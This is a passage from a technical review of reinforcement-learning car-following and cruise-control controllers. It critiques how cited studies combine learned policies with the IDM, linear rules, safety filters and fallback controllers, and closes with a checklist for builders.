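Putting the IDM into the model lowered the final reward by 5%, although it made the traffic smoother. Adding the starting controller then raised the reward by 7%. Each result is an average of only three training runs, so differences of this size may be partly luck. The comparison includes neither the starting controller with plain TRPO nor the starting controller on its own. The second omission is serious because the ring copies the set-up of Stern and colleagues' experiment, for which the controller was a natural choice.

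The gains were larger elsewhere. On the figure-eight track, the full method earned a reward of 863, against 542 for TRPO, and the cars averaged 6.4 m/s instead of 1.8. At the merge it earned 493, against 450 for the best alternative. Sheng and colleagues also replaced TRPO with PPO and reported a reward 483% higher than that of PPO alone. The same increase over PPO's ring score of 1,057 would give more than 6,000, over three times the best score in the study, so the two experiments can't have used the same reward scale.

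The test also favours the IDM because the human drivers in SUMO are IDM cars with random noise added to their acceleration. The learner's model therefore starts with the right formula, and the network would have much more to correct with real drivers. The study reports no safety figures because collisions were rare for every method. The policy could accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s², and stopping at that rate from the merge's average speed of 17.4 m/s takes about 150 m.

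The car no longer uses the IDM after this kind of training. The formula can make training more efficient, but the IDM's braking argument and string-stability condition do not apply to the resulting policy.

### Letting the policy change only the settings

The opposite arrangement keeps the rule in full control of the acceleration and lets the policy adjust the rule's parameters. Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues do this with ACC cars near a motorway on-ramp in *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control*. Every 2.5 s, their roadside policy receives the average speed and density on 19 stretches of road, each about 100 m long, and sends a time gap to all connected cars on the two stretches just before the merge. Longer gaps there thin out the traffic and leave room for merging cars. The simulated ACC cars follow the IDM, so the time gap they receive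 replaces the IDM's T.

In simulations of a 2 km section of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, this raised average speed by up to 10.6% over human traffic, up to 6.7% over a fixed reduced speed limit, and up to 3.4% over an RL policy that set speed limits. These gains are for traffic in which every car takes commands, and they shrink when fewer cars are connected.

Veksler and colleagues assume that the production ACC handles safety. Their policy can set a time gap between 1.5 and 6 s, and since the cars' default is 1.5 s, it can only lengthen the gap. Their other variant sets a distance between 0 and 30 m, which can be shorter than the default of 2.5 m.

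A longer gap is safer once the car has reached it, but increasing the desired gap too quickly can cause hard braking. For example, an IDM car with the parameters published in 2000 and T = 1.5 s follows steadily at 25 m/s with a gap of 47.8 m. If the policy raises T to 6 s in one step, the desired gap jumps to 152 m and the car brakes at 6.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop in front of any car behind it. If the policy instead raises T by 0.1 s, the car brakes at less than 0.1 m/s². A policy that sets parameters therefore needs limits on both their range and how fast they change.

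The range needs checking too. Chu and Kalabić (2019), in *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for CACC in mixed-autonomy vehicle platoons*, put a policy on top of the optimal-velocity model, in which the gap determines a target speed V:

acceleration = α · (V(gap) − own speed) + β · (leader's speed − own speed)

The target speed rises from zero at a gap of 5 m to 30 m/s at a "full-speed" gap. Every 0.2 s, the policy resets each automated car's full-speed gap to a value between 10 and 60 m, while α and β stay at 0.4. At 15 m/s, the policy can therefore choose a steady gap between 7.5 and 32.5 m.

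They simulated eight cars, every second one automated. The first had to close an 80 m gap to the leader. With a fixed full-speed gap, the platoon took about 40 s to settle, the last car's speed swung between 5 and 25 m/s, and its gap fell below 5 m. With the learned settings, the platoon settled within 20 s and all the cars followed nearly the same speed profile.

The underlying rule contributed little to this damping, which came from a central controller that continually changed the rule's settings using the states of all the automated cars and of human-driven cars within 40 m of them. The optimal-velocity model is string-stable when α + 2β ≥ 2V′, where V′ is the increase in target speed per metre of gap. At 15 m/s and with these gains, this requires a full-speed gap of at least 83.5 m, so every setting the policy may choose amplifies slow waves if it stays fixed. If the link fails and the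 settings freeze, the platoon goes back to amplifying waves.

A follow-up shows that letting a learned policy set the controller's parameters does not by itself prevent crashes. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020) let each car's policy choose 0 or 0.5 for each of α and β every 0.1 s. With both at zero, the car holds its speed even if the gap is closing. Six learning algorithms produced no collisions in 50 test runs of the catch-up task. When the platoon had to slow to 15 m/s over 30 s, between 8 and 50 of the 50 runs ended in a collision, depending on the algorithm. Chu and colleagues left safety methods out of their study. They suggest that the simple low-level rule may explain why disturbances persisted down the platoon.

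The restriction therefore guarantees only properties that hold for every allowed setting and for the switches between them. A builder can work out many of these properties in advance for the IDM. For example, with the acceleration, braking and minimum-gap values of Jiang and colleagues, the string-stability limit without delay is a time gap of T = 0.82 s. The policy may then choose any longer gap, but not the 0.6 s used in a CACC string, unless the rule also uses radio data.

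### A linear rule with a stability check

Yi, Xu and Wang (2026), in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, build the check into the controller. Their rule is

acceleration = k₁ · (gap − 2 m − T · own speed) + k₂ · (leader's speed − own speed) + k₃ · (leader's acceleration)

with T = 1.1 s and the leader's acceleration arriving 0.2 s late. A TD3 network chooses the three gains at every step. The program then tests them, and for slow waves the test is

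k₂T + ½k₁T² + k₃ ≥ 1

This is the test that the Infiniti's factory ACC failed with a score of 0.22, plus a term for the radio data. With the Infiniti's other gains, k₃ would have to be at least 0.78. A second condition covers quicker waves and limits how large the gains can be when the car responds with a lag. If the network's gains fail, the program searches a growing box around them for a set that passes. If it finds none, it keeps the original gains, so the guarantee depends on the search succeeding. In the reported tests, the gains in use passed at every step.

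The check is exact for small waves. All three inputs are zero in steady following, so only the gains the network returns at that point affect a small disturbance. In a large disturbance the gains change from step to step, so a condition derived for constant gains does not prove that the wave shrinks.

Anyone who copies the method should derive the conditions again. The second condition should contain 2τ(k₁T + k₂), where τ is the lag of the car's response, but the paper prints 2τ(k₁ + k₂T). The difference is small at T = 1.1 s and larger at 0.6 s. The derivation also assumes non-negative gains, but the paper lists a range of −2 to 2 for each. With k₁ = −0.5, k₂ = 0.5 and k₃ = 0, the printed conditions hold, but the car moves away from its desired gap. Forcing k₁ to be positive removes this fault.

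The check does not prevent collisions either. Gains of k₁ = 1, k₂ = 0.4 and k₃ = 0 pass the slow-wave test, and they also pass the second condition if the car's lag is below about a third of a second. If a car with these gains is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m behind a stationary vehicle, the gap is 26 m longer than the rule's target. The command is therefore 26 − 8 = +18 m/s², and the car accelerates at Yi and colleagues' limit of 3 m/s². It begins to brake only when 35 m remain, and by then it needs to decelerate at about 7 m/s² to stop in time. The IDM would have braked from the start. A trained policy should learn to avoid such gains, since its reward penalises a short TTC, but the controller's structure permits them.

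Yi and colleagues trained on 900 recordings from Interstate 80 and tested on 386 others. The risk score in the table adds up over time how far TTC falls below 3 s.

| Controller | Risk score | Mean squared jerk (m²/s⁶) | Time gap | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gains | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.41 s | 0.71 |
| TD3 setting the acceleration | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.39 s | 0.88 |
| DDPG setting the acceleration | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.39 s | 0.94 |
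| CACC rule with fixed gains | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.44 s | 1.01 |
| Human drivers | 9.13 | 0.68 | 1.65 s | 1.04 |

Learned gains beat direct control on risk, comfort and damping with nearly the same time gap. Because the three learned controllers share one reward, this is better evidence for a built-in rule than most of the studies here provide. But the fixed-gain rule is a weak benchmark, because its gains come from a 2006 design, fail the stability check and were never tuned for this reward. A search for the best three constant gains would show how much the network adds by varying them.

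In a simulated platoon of ten cars, each car's damping ratio relative to the one ahead rose from 0.45 for the first car to 0.86 for the tenth. In a platoon of 100, it levelled off at about 0.98. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the disturbance having largely died out. A more specific explanation is that the first cars filter out the quick changes and leave the slow waves, which any follower passes on almost unchanged.

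The drawback of this structure is that it fixes the steady gap. Behind a leader at constant speed, the rule settles at 2 m plus 1.1 s of travel for any positive k₁. The reward peaks at a gap of 1.26 s, which the car can hold only at 12.5 m/s. If the policy should also learn how closely to follow, it must output T as well, and the check must cover all four numbers.

### The IDM as partner, input or teacher

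*Longitudinal Control of Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines a deep RL controller, TD3, with the IDM because a trained network's inner workings are opaque, which is a risk in a real vehicle. The study uses a network because it computes its action faster than model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. Zhou and colleagues list a 2024 combination of the same two parts among the IDM's extensions and credit it with better control, safety and efficiency.

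How much of the IDM's protection such a hybrid keeps depends on how it combines the two outputs. If it averages them with equal weight and the network outputs zero while the car approaches a standing vehicle, the average halves the IDM's braking. The car then ends up braking at 2b (4 m/s² for b = 2 m/s²) instead of b. If the hybrid takes the lower of the two accelerations, the network can only make the car more cautious than the IDM would.

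Zhou and colleagues also describe one design that gives the policy the IDM's acceleration as an extra input, and another that builds the reward from the IDM's parameters, such as the desired time gap and the comfortable deceleration. Both can help a network find sensible behaviour, but neither restricts what the network does, because it may ignore the input or trade one reward term against another.

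The IDM can also supply demonstrations for a policy to imitate. Sheng and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sun and colleagues, who trained a policy on IDM-generated examples of ideal car-following before RL began. Sheng and colleagues warn that such a policy may inherit the IDM's simplifications. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar method in which a model predictive controller supplied the demonstrations and DDPG converged faster.

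Unlike a human demonstrator, the IDM can compute an acceleration for any state. Recordings of good driving contain almost no moments just before a crash, so a policy that imitates them has few examples of how to respond. With the IDM, an engineer can sample gaps and speeds at random, including dangerous ones, and train the policy on the acceleration computed for each combination.

A policy gradually loses what it learned by imitation once RL starts to change its weights. The survey describes countering this with a penalty on the statistical distance between the policy and an imitated expert. If both choose accelerations from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², that distance is 0.5 when their averages differ by 0.5 m/s², 2 at 1 m/s² and 32 at 4 m/s². The penalty therefore rises steeply as the policy departs further from the expert. With the IDM as the expert, the penalty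 would discourage a policy from cancelling an emergency stop, but also from softening the IDM's overreactions after a cut-in.

Some recent designs use the IDM only for other cars. For example, *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the IDM and a lane-change model, MOBIL, to control the surrounding traffic.

### Does a driving rule speed up learning?

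Chu and Kalabić give the clearest measurement of the speedup. They trained two policies with the same algorithm and settings, one that chose the full-speed gap and one that chose the acceleration. The gap policy settled before 200,000 training steps, while the acceleration policy needed about 400,000 to earn a similar reward and had still not settled when training ended at a million. Choosing the gap therefore made learning at least twice as fast, on a single task that always began from the same state. When the gap policy controlled all eight cars instead of four, it failed to learn until Chu and Kalabić narrowed the allowed range from 10–60 m to 20–50 m.

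Yi and colleagues found that the policy that set gains converged sooner and to a higher reward than TD3 and DDPG. They tuned the exploration noise separately for their method and for TD3, which makes the comparison fairer. But noise on a gain has almost no effect when the car is near its desired gap, whereas noise on the acceleration constantly disturbs the car's motion. Part of the faster learning may come from this smoother exploration.

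Sheng and colleagues' full method also earned more reward in the first rounds of training than the methods they compared it with. On the ring road, its final reward was 3% higher than plain TRPO's, but it took 37% more computing time. Whether it trains faster overall depends on how long each driving step takes. On real cars, saving steps justifies a lot of extra computing, but in SUMO plain TRPO may finish first. Sheng and colleagues also prove that the starting controller gives training a better start than random weights, but the proof assumes that this controller scores higher than a random policy, which is nearly the same claim.

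Neither these experiments nor the study by Jiang and colleagues isolates the effect of using the IDM as the base or teacher of a cruise-control policy. The evidence that a prior can double learning speed comes from simpler rules, so the same gain is plausible for the IDM but untested. The one experiment that compares results with and without the IDM found a steadier result and a slightly lower reward with it. Many designs still use no rule. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a TD3 network sets the acceleration anywhere within ±5 m/s² ten times a second.

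A cautious prior can also slow learning. Yi and colleagues publish the constants of their time-gap reward, which runs from 0 at 1.26 s down to −1. With the IDM parameters from 2000, the equilibrium time gap at 30 m/s is 2.8 s, which scores −0.81, and the policy can still learn that following more closely raises the reward. At 33 m/s, the IDM's gap grows to 8.4 s and the score is −0.9999. Shortening that gap by a second improves the score by only about 0.0002, which the jerk penalty for closing up could easily outweigh, so a policy that explores near the IDM gains almost nothing by moving away from it.

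The remedy is to repair the prior before training by using IDM+ or the Improved IDM with T near the rewarded time gap. The policy then starts close to the reward peak at every speed below the desired one. To test whether the prior helps, a builder can train the same network with and without it for the same number of steps, using at least five random seeds each, and plot the tuned rule's score as a horizontal line. If the curve with the prior starts at that line and stays there, training has not improved on the rule.

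## Limiting or replacing the learned action

A trained policy can still output a dangerous acceleration in a situation its training never covered. Designers can penalise risky behaviour in the reward, put a safety filter between the policy and the car, or let a fallback controller take over when the policy's action looks bad. In the studies below, only filters come with a proof of safety, and each proof relies on assumptions about brakes, delays or the car ahead that may not hold in real traffic.

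### Penalties in the reward

A penalty guarantees nothing, because the policy weighs the cost of a collision against everything else it earns. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, trained a connected car to leave a lane of mixed traffic and join the back of a platoon in the next lane. A successful join earns 100 points, a failed one costs 50 and a collision costs 10,000. Leaving out the smaller terms, an attempt with collision probability p beats a certain failure if

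100(1 − p) − 10,000p > −50

which holds for any p below 1.5%. The best of their three algorithms, PPO, ended with a collision rate below 1%, about what this reward tolerates. Early in training, when the other two algorithms acted mostly at random, about 10% of attempts ended in a collision.

Many rewards also penalise a short TTC, but TTC does not detect close following when both vehicles travel at the same speed. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Car-Following for AVs* (2024) reports simulations in which a controller trained with a TTC threshold could crash in both training and testing.

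### PERPL

PERPL (Physics-Enhanced Residual Policy Learning) combines a safety filter with a residual policy. Long, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Enhanced Residual Policy Learning (PERPL) for safety cruising*, use a linear rule as the base:

acceleration = 0.62 · (gap − 4 m − 2 s · own speed) + 0.37 · (leader's speed − own speed)

The base controller scores 1.98 on the string-stability test for linear rules, where 1 is a pass, although that test ignores delay. A PPO policy adds a correction to the controller's output. A barrier then makes the smallest change to the sum needed for the time gap at the next step to be between 1 and 3 s. The simulated car reaches a commanded acceleration with a lag of 0.2 s and receives radio data that are 0.3 s old.

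The training set contained 100 recorded motorway drives of 50 s each. The test sets were 100 other recorded drives and 100 "extrapolation" drives, in which the leader's acceleration and braking were exaggerated to beyond 3 m/s².

| Controller | Time gap error, test drives | Time gap error, extrapolation drives | Barrier active, extrapolation drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0.37 s | 1.73 s | 0% |
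| PPO alone | 0.17 s | 2.43 s | 7.92% |
| PERPL | 0.15 s | 0.42 s | 0% |

PPO alone was nearly as accurate as PERPL on familiar drives but much worse on unfamiliar ones, which is good evidence for keeping a rule under the learned policy. The differences were smaller in a platoon of ten vehicles, three of them automated, where the damping ratio was 0.558 for PERPL, 0.575 for PPO alone and 0.616 for the linear rule. The study uses the IDM only to model the human drivers.

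The barrier can command harder braking than any road car can deliver. In one extrapolation drive, the leader braked at 2.7 m/s². The linear rule and PERPL braked at about 3 m/s², but PPO alone braked at only 1.7 m/s². PPO's time gap shrank until it crossed the 1 s limit, and the barrier then commanded braking at 12.1 m/s². The barrier doesn't act until the next step would break the limit, and then it corrects the whole violation in a single step. At 20 m/s, correcting a time gap that is 0.06 s too short takes a speed cut of 1.2 m/s, which in a 0.1 s step means braking at 12 m/s². The guarantee therefore assumes unlimited braking. It also covers training if the barrier is active then, as the control equation implies, but the published training procedure doesn't list the barrier as a step.

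The 3 s upper limit is not a safety condition. At 2 m/s the linear rule aims for a gap of 8 m, or 4 s, so a barrier that applied the limit to the whole gap would push the car forward in a slow queue.

The table's figures for the linear rule also seem inconsistent. Its barrier never acted, which implies that the time gap stayed between 1 and 3 s, within 1 s of the 2 s target. The root-mean-square error then couldn't exceed 1 s, but it was 1.73 s. Perhaps the two figures define the time gap differently, since the error leaves out the 4 m standstill distance.

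### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function starts to restrict the car before it reaches the limit. Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the margin h = gap − 0.3 s · own speed and require that h never falls faster than k·h, where k is a positive number. As the margin shrinks, so does the speed at which the car may use it up. For the acceleration this means

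acceleration ≤ (leader's speed − own speed + k·h) / 0.3 s

For a car travelling at 25 m/s and closing on the vehicle ahead at 1 m/s, the time-gap limit corresponds to a gap of 7.5 m. With k at its starting value of 1 per second, the filter prevents the car from accelerating once the gap is below 8.5 m, and requires gradually more braking as the gap shrinks further. The margin stays positive if it is positive at the start and the condition holds at every moment.

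The formula can still produce a braking command that exceeds what the car can deliver. Zhou, Yan and Yang add a constraint that keeps the closing speed below 0.3 s times the maximum braking. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², the limit is 1.5 m/s at any distance. Cars in a platoon that already travel at the same speed can easily stay within this limit, but a car on cruise control that approaches a slow truck 200 m ahead violates it immediately. The constraint also fails when the leader brakes much harder than the follower can. The model also omits lag and radio delay.

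The filter runs both during and after training. The program also computes how the filter's change to the action depends on the policy's output, so training can adjust the network and k together. Training with the filter converged faster than plain PPO.

Their filter also protects the human drivers behind the automated car by letting the car speed up when one of them closes in. These constraints are soft because they can conflict with the car's own safety, so the program may violate them with a penalty. In a simulated platoon of five, the filter enlarged by almost 60% the set of braking manoeuvres by the car ahead that the automated car survived. When a driver behind accelerated by mistake, the situation became unsafe 0.8 s later on average. The human drivers follow the optimal-velocity model, so the study does not use the IDM.

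### An analytic safe speed

Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, use the condition that the car must always be able to stop at least 2 m behind a leader that brakes as hard as it can:

gap ≥ distance covered in this step + v²/(2d) − u²/(2D) + 2 m

Here v is the follower's speed at the end of the step, u is the leader's current speed, and d and D are the maximum decelerations of the follower and the leader. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed.

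If the condition holds at one step, full braking ensures that it holds at the next, because the follower uses exactly the stopping distance the formula allowed for and the leader travels at least as far as the formula assumed. The car therefore always has a permitted action, which PERPL's barrier can't guarantee with real brakes.

The proof needs d to be no larger than D, because the formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose a car at 25 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and its leader, at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s². The follower stops in 39 m and the leader in 50 m, so a gap of 2 m would satisfy the formula. But the cars close by 3.1 m before their speeds match, so they collide. Shi and colleagues therefore assume that the follower never brakes harder than its leader.

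Their network outputs a number between −3 and 3, which the program scales linearly to the range from full braking to the highest safe acceleration. Every output therefore gives a permitted acceleration, in training and in use, so no filter has to correct it. However, the same output gives different accelerations as the safe limit changes. With maximum braking of 5 m/s², an output of zero gives −1 m/s² when the limit is 3 m/s² and −2.5 m/s² when it is 0.

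In simulations of a motorway interchange near Toronto, SECRM-2D never crashed. In the emergency-braking test, where the cars ahead braked at 3 m/s², the IDM with a lane-change model crashed in 6% of runs, Gipps' model in 12% and a PPO policy with collision penalties in 24%. Two things weaken the comparison. Shi and colleagues describe Gipps' model as driving at this same safe speed, but they don't explain why it crashed in a test without lane changes. Their merging results for the IDM, Gipps and PPO are also identical to those from a different test, which looks like a copying error.

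The guarantee also depends on knowing both cars' braking rates. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and equal braking rates, the formula gives a minimum gap of 4.5 m at 25 m/s. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² and its leader at 8 m/s², the minimum gap rises to 28 m.

### The robust action governor

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, compute the set of dangerous states in advance. They start with the states that break the rule, here a time gap outside 1 to 2 s. They then add every state from which some behaviour of the leader would force the car into this set within one step, whatever the car does, and repeat this ten times. The method resembles the grid calculation for a capped IDM in the section on collisions, except that the car may choose any acceleration within its limits. During driving, an optimiser finds the acceleration closest to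 the policy's that keeps the next state out of the dangerous set for every permitted move of the leader. This took about 30 ms per 0.5 s step on a desktop computer.

In 20 training runs with the governor, the car never broke the time-gap limits, although its initial controller aimed for a gap of 2.5 s. Without the governor, violations were frequent at the start of training and still occurred occasionally after it.

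The leader in this calculation never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s², a bound Li and colleagues took from a standard city driving cycle. The follower can brake at 3 m/s². If both travel at 25 m/s and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the leader stops in 39 m and the follower needs 104 m, so they collide even at the longest gap the governor allows, 50 m. The calculation also covers only ten steps, or 5 s, but the proof requires it to continue until the set stops growing.

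During training, the program assigns the reward earned by the corrected action to the policy's original action. The policy therefore never learns that its original action was dangerous, so the governor should stay in place after training.

These filters disagree about the same state. Take a car at 25 m/s, 15 m behind a leader at the same speed, which is the 0.6 s gap of a CACC string:

| Filter | What it does |
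|---|---|
| PERPL, 1 to 3 s | demands about 95 m/s² of braking in one 0.1 s step |
| Barrier function, 0.3 s | nothing |
| SECRM-2D, equal brakes | nothing |
| SECRM-2D, own brakes 5 m/s², leader's 8 m/s² | orders full braking |
| Action governor, 1 to 2 s | finds no permitted acceleration |

A designer who adds one of these filters to a CACC policy has to choose the limits for CACC gaps first.

### Switching to another controller

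*Hybrid Car-Following Strategy Based on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that runs a learned policy and a CACC rule side by side. Every 0.2 s, the controller computes the reward each acceleration would earn in the next step and applies the one with the higher reward. When it switches between the policy and the rule, it applies the average of the two accelerations for one step.

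In a 20 s test with eight followers, the summed speed error relative to the first car was 25 m/s for the hybrid, 146 for the policy alone and 159 for the CACC rule alone. This is a real gain in smoothness, but the reward contains only that speed error and the jerk, not the gap, so the trigger can't detect that a car is about to hit its leader. Yan and colleagues prove that the jerk stays below 30 m/s³, but a car whose acceleration lies between −3 and 3 m/s² can't exceed that in a 0.2 s step anyway.

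*Adaptive Kalman-based hybrid car following strategy using TD3 and CACC* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) later tested the idea by counting collisions over 6,840 runs, with one to four automated cars placed among IDM drivers behind 456 recorded leaders. The reward includes terms for time to collision and for the gap. The learned policy alone had 58 collisions, the 2021 hybrid had one, and the new version had none.

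The hybrid switched too late to avoid its one collision. One step before impact, the car was 9 cm from its leader, travelling at 19.8 m/s against the leader's 18.1 m/s, and braking at 2.9 m/s², close to its limit of 3 m/s². Avoiding the collision would have taken 16 m/s² even if the leader had held its speed. The leader was also braking, at about 2.5 m/s², so even at full braking the follower needed a gap of about 3 m to remove the speed difference. The new version predicts both controllers' rewards several steps ahead and gives the CACC rule more weight when its predicted reward is higher, so the rule can intervene sooner. It is unclear whether the new version is safer than the 2021 hybrid, because the difference between one collision and none in 6,840 runs could easily be chance.

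In their platoon-joining study, Yin and colleagues replaced the TTC penalty in the reward with an external shield that blocks a lane change if TTC to either neighbour in the platoon lane is below 2 s. They report results with the shield for the four settings with the densest platoon traffic. Collisions fell to zero, apart from 0.1% for PPO in the busiest setting, and the car abandoned 2.8 to 8.3% of its attempts. PPO succeeded in 94.4 to 96.9% of attempts with the shield, compared with more than 97.5% with the penalty. They did not report results for the shield and penalty together, though a builder would want both. Like the TTC penalty, the shield does not stop a car from pulling in one metre ahead of another platoon if their speeds match.

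None of the studies in this section uses the IDM as its fallback. Yan and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues fall back on a CACC rule, and Yin and colleagues abandon the manoeuvre. The scheme by Cao and colleagues comes closest, since it uses the learned policy only where that policy outperforms the rule. The evidence for an IDM fallback therefore comes from other tests, such as the comparison in which the IDM never collided when given parameters from the wrong run.

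### An IDM takeover at a CACC distance

Suppose a learned CACC policy holds a car 15 m behind its leader, both at 25 m/s, and the plain IDM takes over. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, the desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 = 39.5 m, and the acceleration is

3 × (1 − 0.32 − (39.5/15)²) = −18.8 m/s²

With the parameters from 2000, the IDM acceleration is −5.2 m/s². The IDM brakes as hard as in an emergency, even though the gap is normal for CACC and the cars aren't closing.

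If the brakes can deliver 8 m/s², the car with the first set brakes at that limit for about a quarter of a second and loses nearly 4 m/s within a second. The car behind, also following at 15 m, has to react to this braking. If a radio failure switches a whole string to the IDM at once, each car's target gap grows from 15 m to 48 m, and the tenth follower has to drop back about 330 m.

The same thing happens in published simulations. Zheng and colleagues start every car 0.6 s behind the one ahead, but their IDM drivers have a T of 1.22 s and a maximum acceleration of 3.79 m/s². At 10 m/s, such a driver brakes at 14.8 m/s² at the start of the run unless the simulator caps the braking.

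The ACC version of the IDM, which softens commands that the leader's present motion doesn't justify, brakes at 2.2 m/s² with the first parameter set and 1.7 m/s² with the second. But it needs the leader's acceleration, which the car no longer receives if the radio fails. If the program then assumes zero while the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the car with the first set starts braking at 2.2 m/s² and increases its braking too slowly. Even with brakes capable of 8 m/s² and no delay, it hits the leader after about 2.7 s at a relative speed of 7 m/s. The plain IDM with the same brakes stops in time. With the correct leader acceleration, the ACC version starts braking at 7.9 m/s². It therefore needs an estimate of that acceleration from radar, and a separate emergency check in case the estimate is late.

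Raising T gradually removes the jolt without that input. At the moment of takeover, the program computes the T for which the IDM's acceleration is zero, here 0.42 s, and then raises it by 0.05 s every second. The car drives about 1.5 m/s slower than its leader, barely brakes, and reaches T = 1.5 s after 22 s. But during those 22 s it follows at short gaps using radar alone. At T = 0.42 s and 25 m/s, a line of such cars damps every wave only if each car responds within about 0.3 s. Raising T more slowly gives a wave more time to grow.

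An earlier trigger helps when the car is closing in on its leader, but it does little about the mismatch between the short gap in CACC and the longer gap the IDM is set to keep. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, the plain IDM must take over at a gap of at least 34 m, or 1.4 s, to keep its braking within 2 m/s². A trigger that early would never let the car follow at 0.6 s, so the fallback in a CACC system has to start from a short desired time gap T.

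### A checklist for builders

- The trigger should ask whether the fallback could still stop the car if the leader braked hard now. Zheng, Yan and colleagues, in *Adaptive hybrid car following strategy using cooperative adaptive cruise control*, the published version of their study, call the choice of when the rule should intervene the key challenge. SECRM-2D's formula can serve as the test if the builder puts in the fallback's own delay and brakes. At 25 m/s with equal brakes, a delay of 0.5 s needs 14.5 m, just inside a CACC gap, and a delay of 1.5 s needs 39.5 m.
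- The fallback needs authority over the brakes. Its command should go through last, with nothing added to it or averaged with it. If the rule orders −5 m/s² and the policy +1, the one-step average in the 2021 hybrid gives −2. The builder should also check whether the command goes through the ordinary cruise-control channel, which may allow far less braking than the car's emergency system.
- The hand-back needs a stricter condition than the takeover, plus a minimum time in between, or the two controllers will alternate. In the 2021 hybrid's first test, switching was very frequent in the first half. By then the fallback may also have opened the gap to 48 m. A policy trained at 0.6 s may never have seen such a gap, so the training runs should include hand-backs.
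- When the radio fails, the fallback must work from the car's own sensors. The CACC rule of Yan and colleagues takes even the position of the car ahead from radio messages, so it would fail together with the policy. The IDM needs only what radar measures. The builder also has to set how many missed messages count as a failure. Three messages at 100 ms are 0.3 s, in which a car at 25 m/s covers half of its 15 m gap.
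- The log should record every intervention, with the action the policy wanted, the action the car took and the state at that moment. A crash count alone hides a policy that relies on its filter. In PERPL's extrapolation drives, the barrier corrected PPO for about 4 s of each 50 s drive on average. A clean record needs many runs as well, because zero collisions in 6,840 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one in about 2,300.
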